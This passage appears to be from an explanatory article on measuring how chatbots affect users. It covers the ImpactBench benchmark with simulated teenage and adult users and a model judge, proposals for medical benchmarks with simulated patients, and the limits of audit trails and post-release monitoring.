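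Simulated users are much cheaper. ImpactBench, published in October 2026 by a team led by researchers at the MIT Media Lab, used them to test ten models. It turned 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks into 809 measures of behaviour that may help or harm a user. Each measure has three scenarios, and each scenario has one version for a teenager and one for an adult. Running every version with all ten models produced 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. One language model played the user and another judged the result.

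The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of tests for it and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, often doing students' work for them. The simulated users had hidden instructions to make the model fail, so the second figure does not measure how often models behave harmfully in ordinary conversations.

The developers' automated judge agreed with the majority view of human experts in 83.3% of the cases reviewed, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Experts also rated the simulated users in 86 conversations and found 81% of them at least somewhat realistic. A simulated user can seem realistic and still differ from people in what it discloses or believes. Training simulated users on real conversations, as in ChatBench, reduces this problem, but testing with real users is still necessary.

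Doctors, teachers and other experts who could not build a benchmark themselves can submit proposals to ImpactBench, and the public can inspect the conversations behind each score. The scores still measure only what the chatbot does. If a chatbot passes by encouraging a student to work through a problem, the score does not measure whether a real student would learn more or just open another chatbot.

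Hua and colleagues propose starting medical benchmarks with the vague, misspelled messages that patients might send. They would combine fixed scripts, which give every model the same facts, with simulated patients who reveal facts only when asked. They would also score questioning, advice and referral separately, so that a model that failed to ask about diabetes would lose marks even if its final recommendation was cautious. Such tests would find more of the chatbot's failures, but would not detect when a patient receives the right advice and ignores it.

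Tests done before release also go out of date because companies keep changing their models. Hua and colleagues warn that an update can change the effect of an instruction like theirs. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) recommends that organisations keep audit trails, review replies and have a way to pass high-stakes cases to someone more senior or expert. An audit trail can help investigators reconstruct what a chatbot told a customer, but only after someone notices that something went wrong.

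Monitoring can cover millions of conversations and catch harms too rare to show up in a trial, but it reduces users' privacy somewhat. A company would have to contact a random sample of users later to find out what they did with the advice. Some would not reply, and those who had come to harm might be among the hardest to reach.
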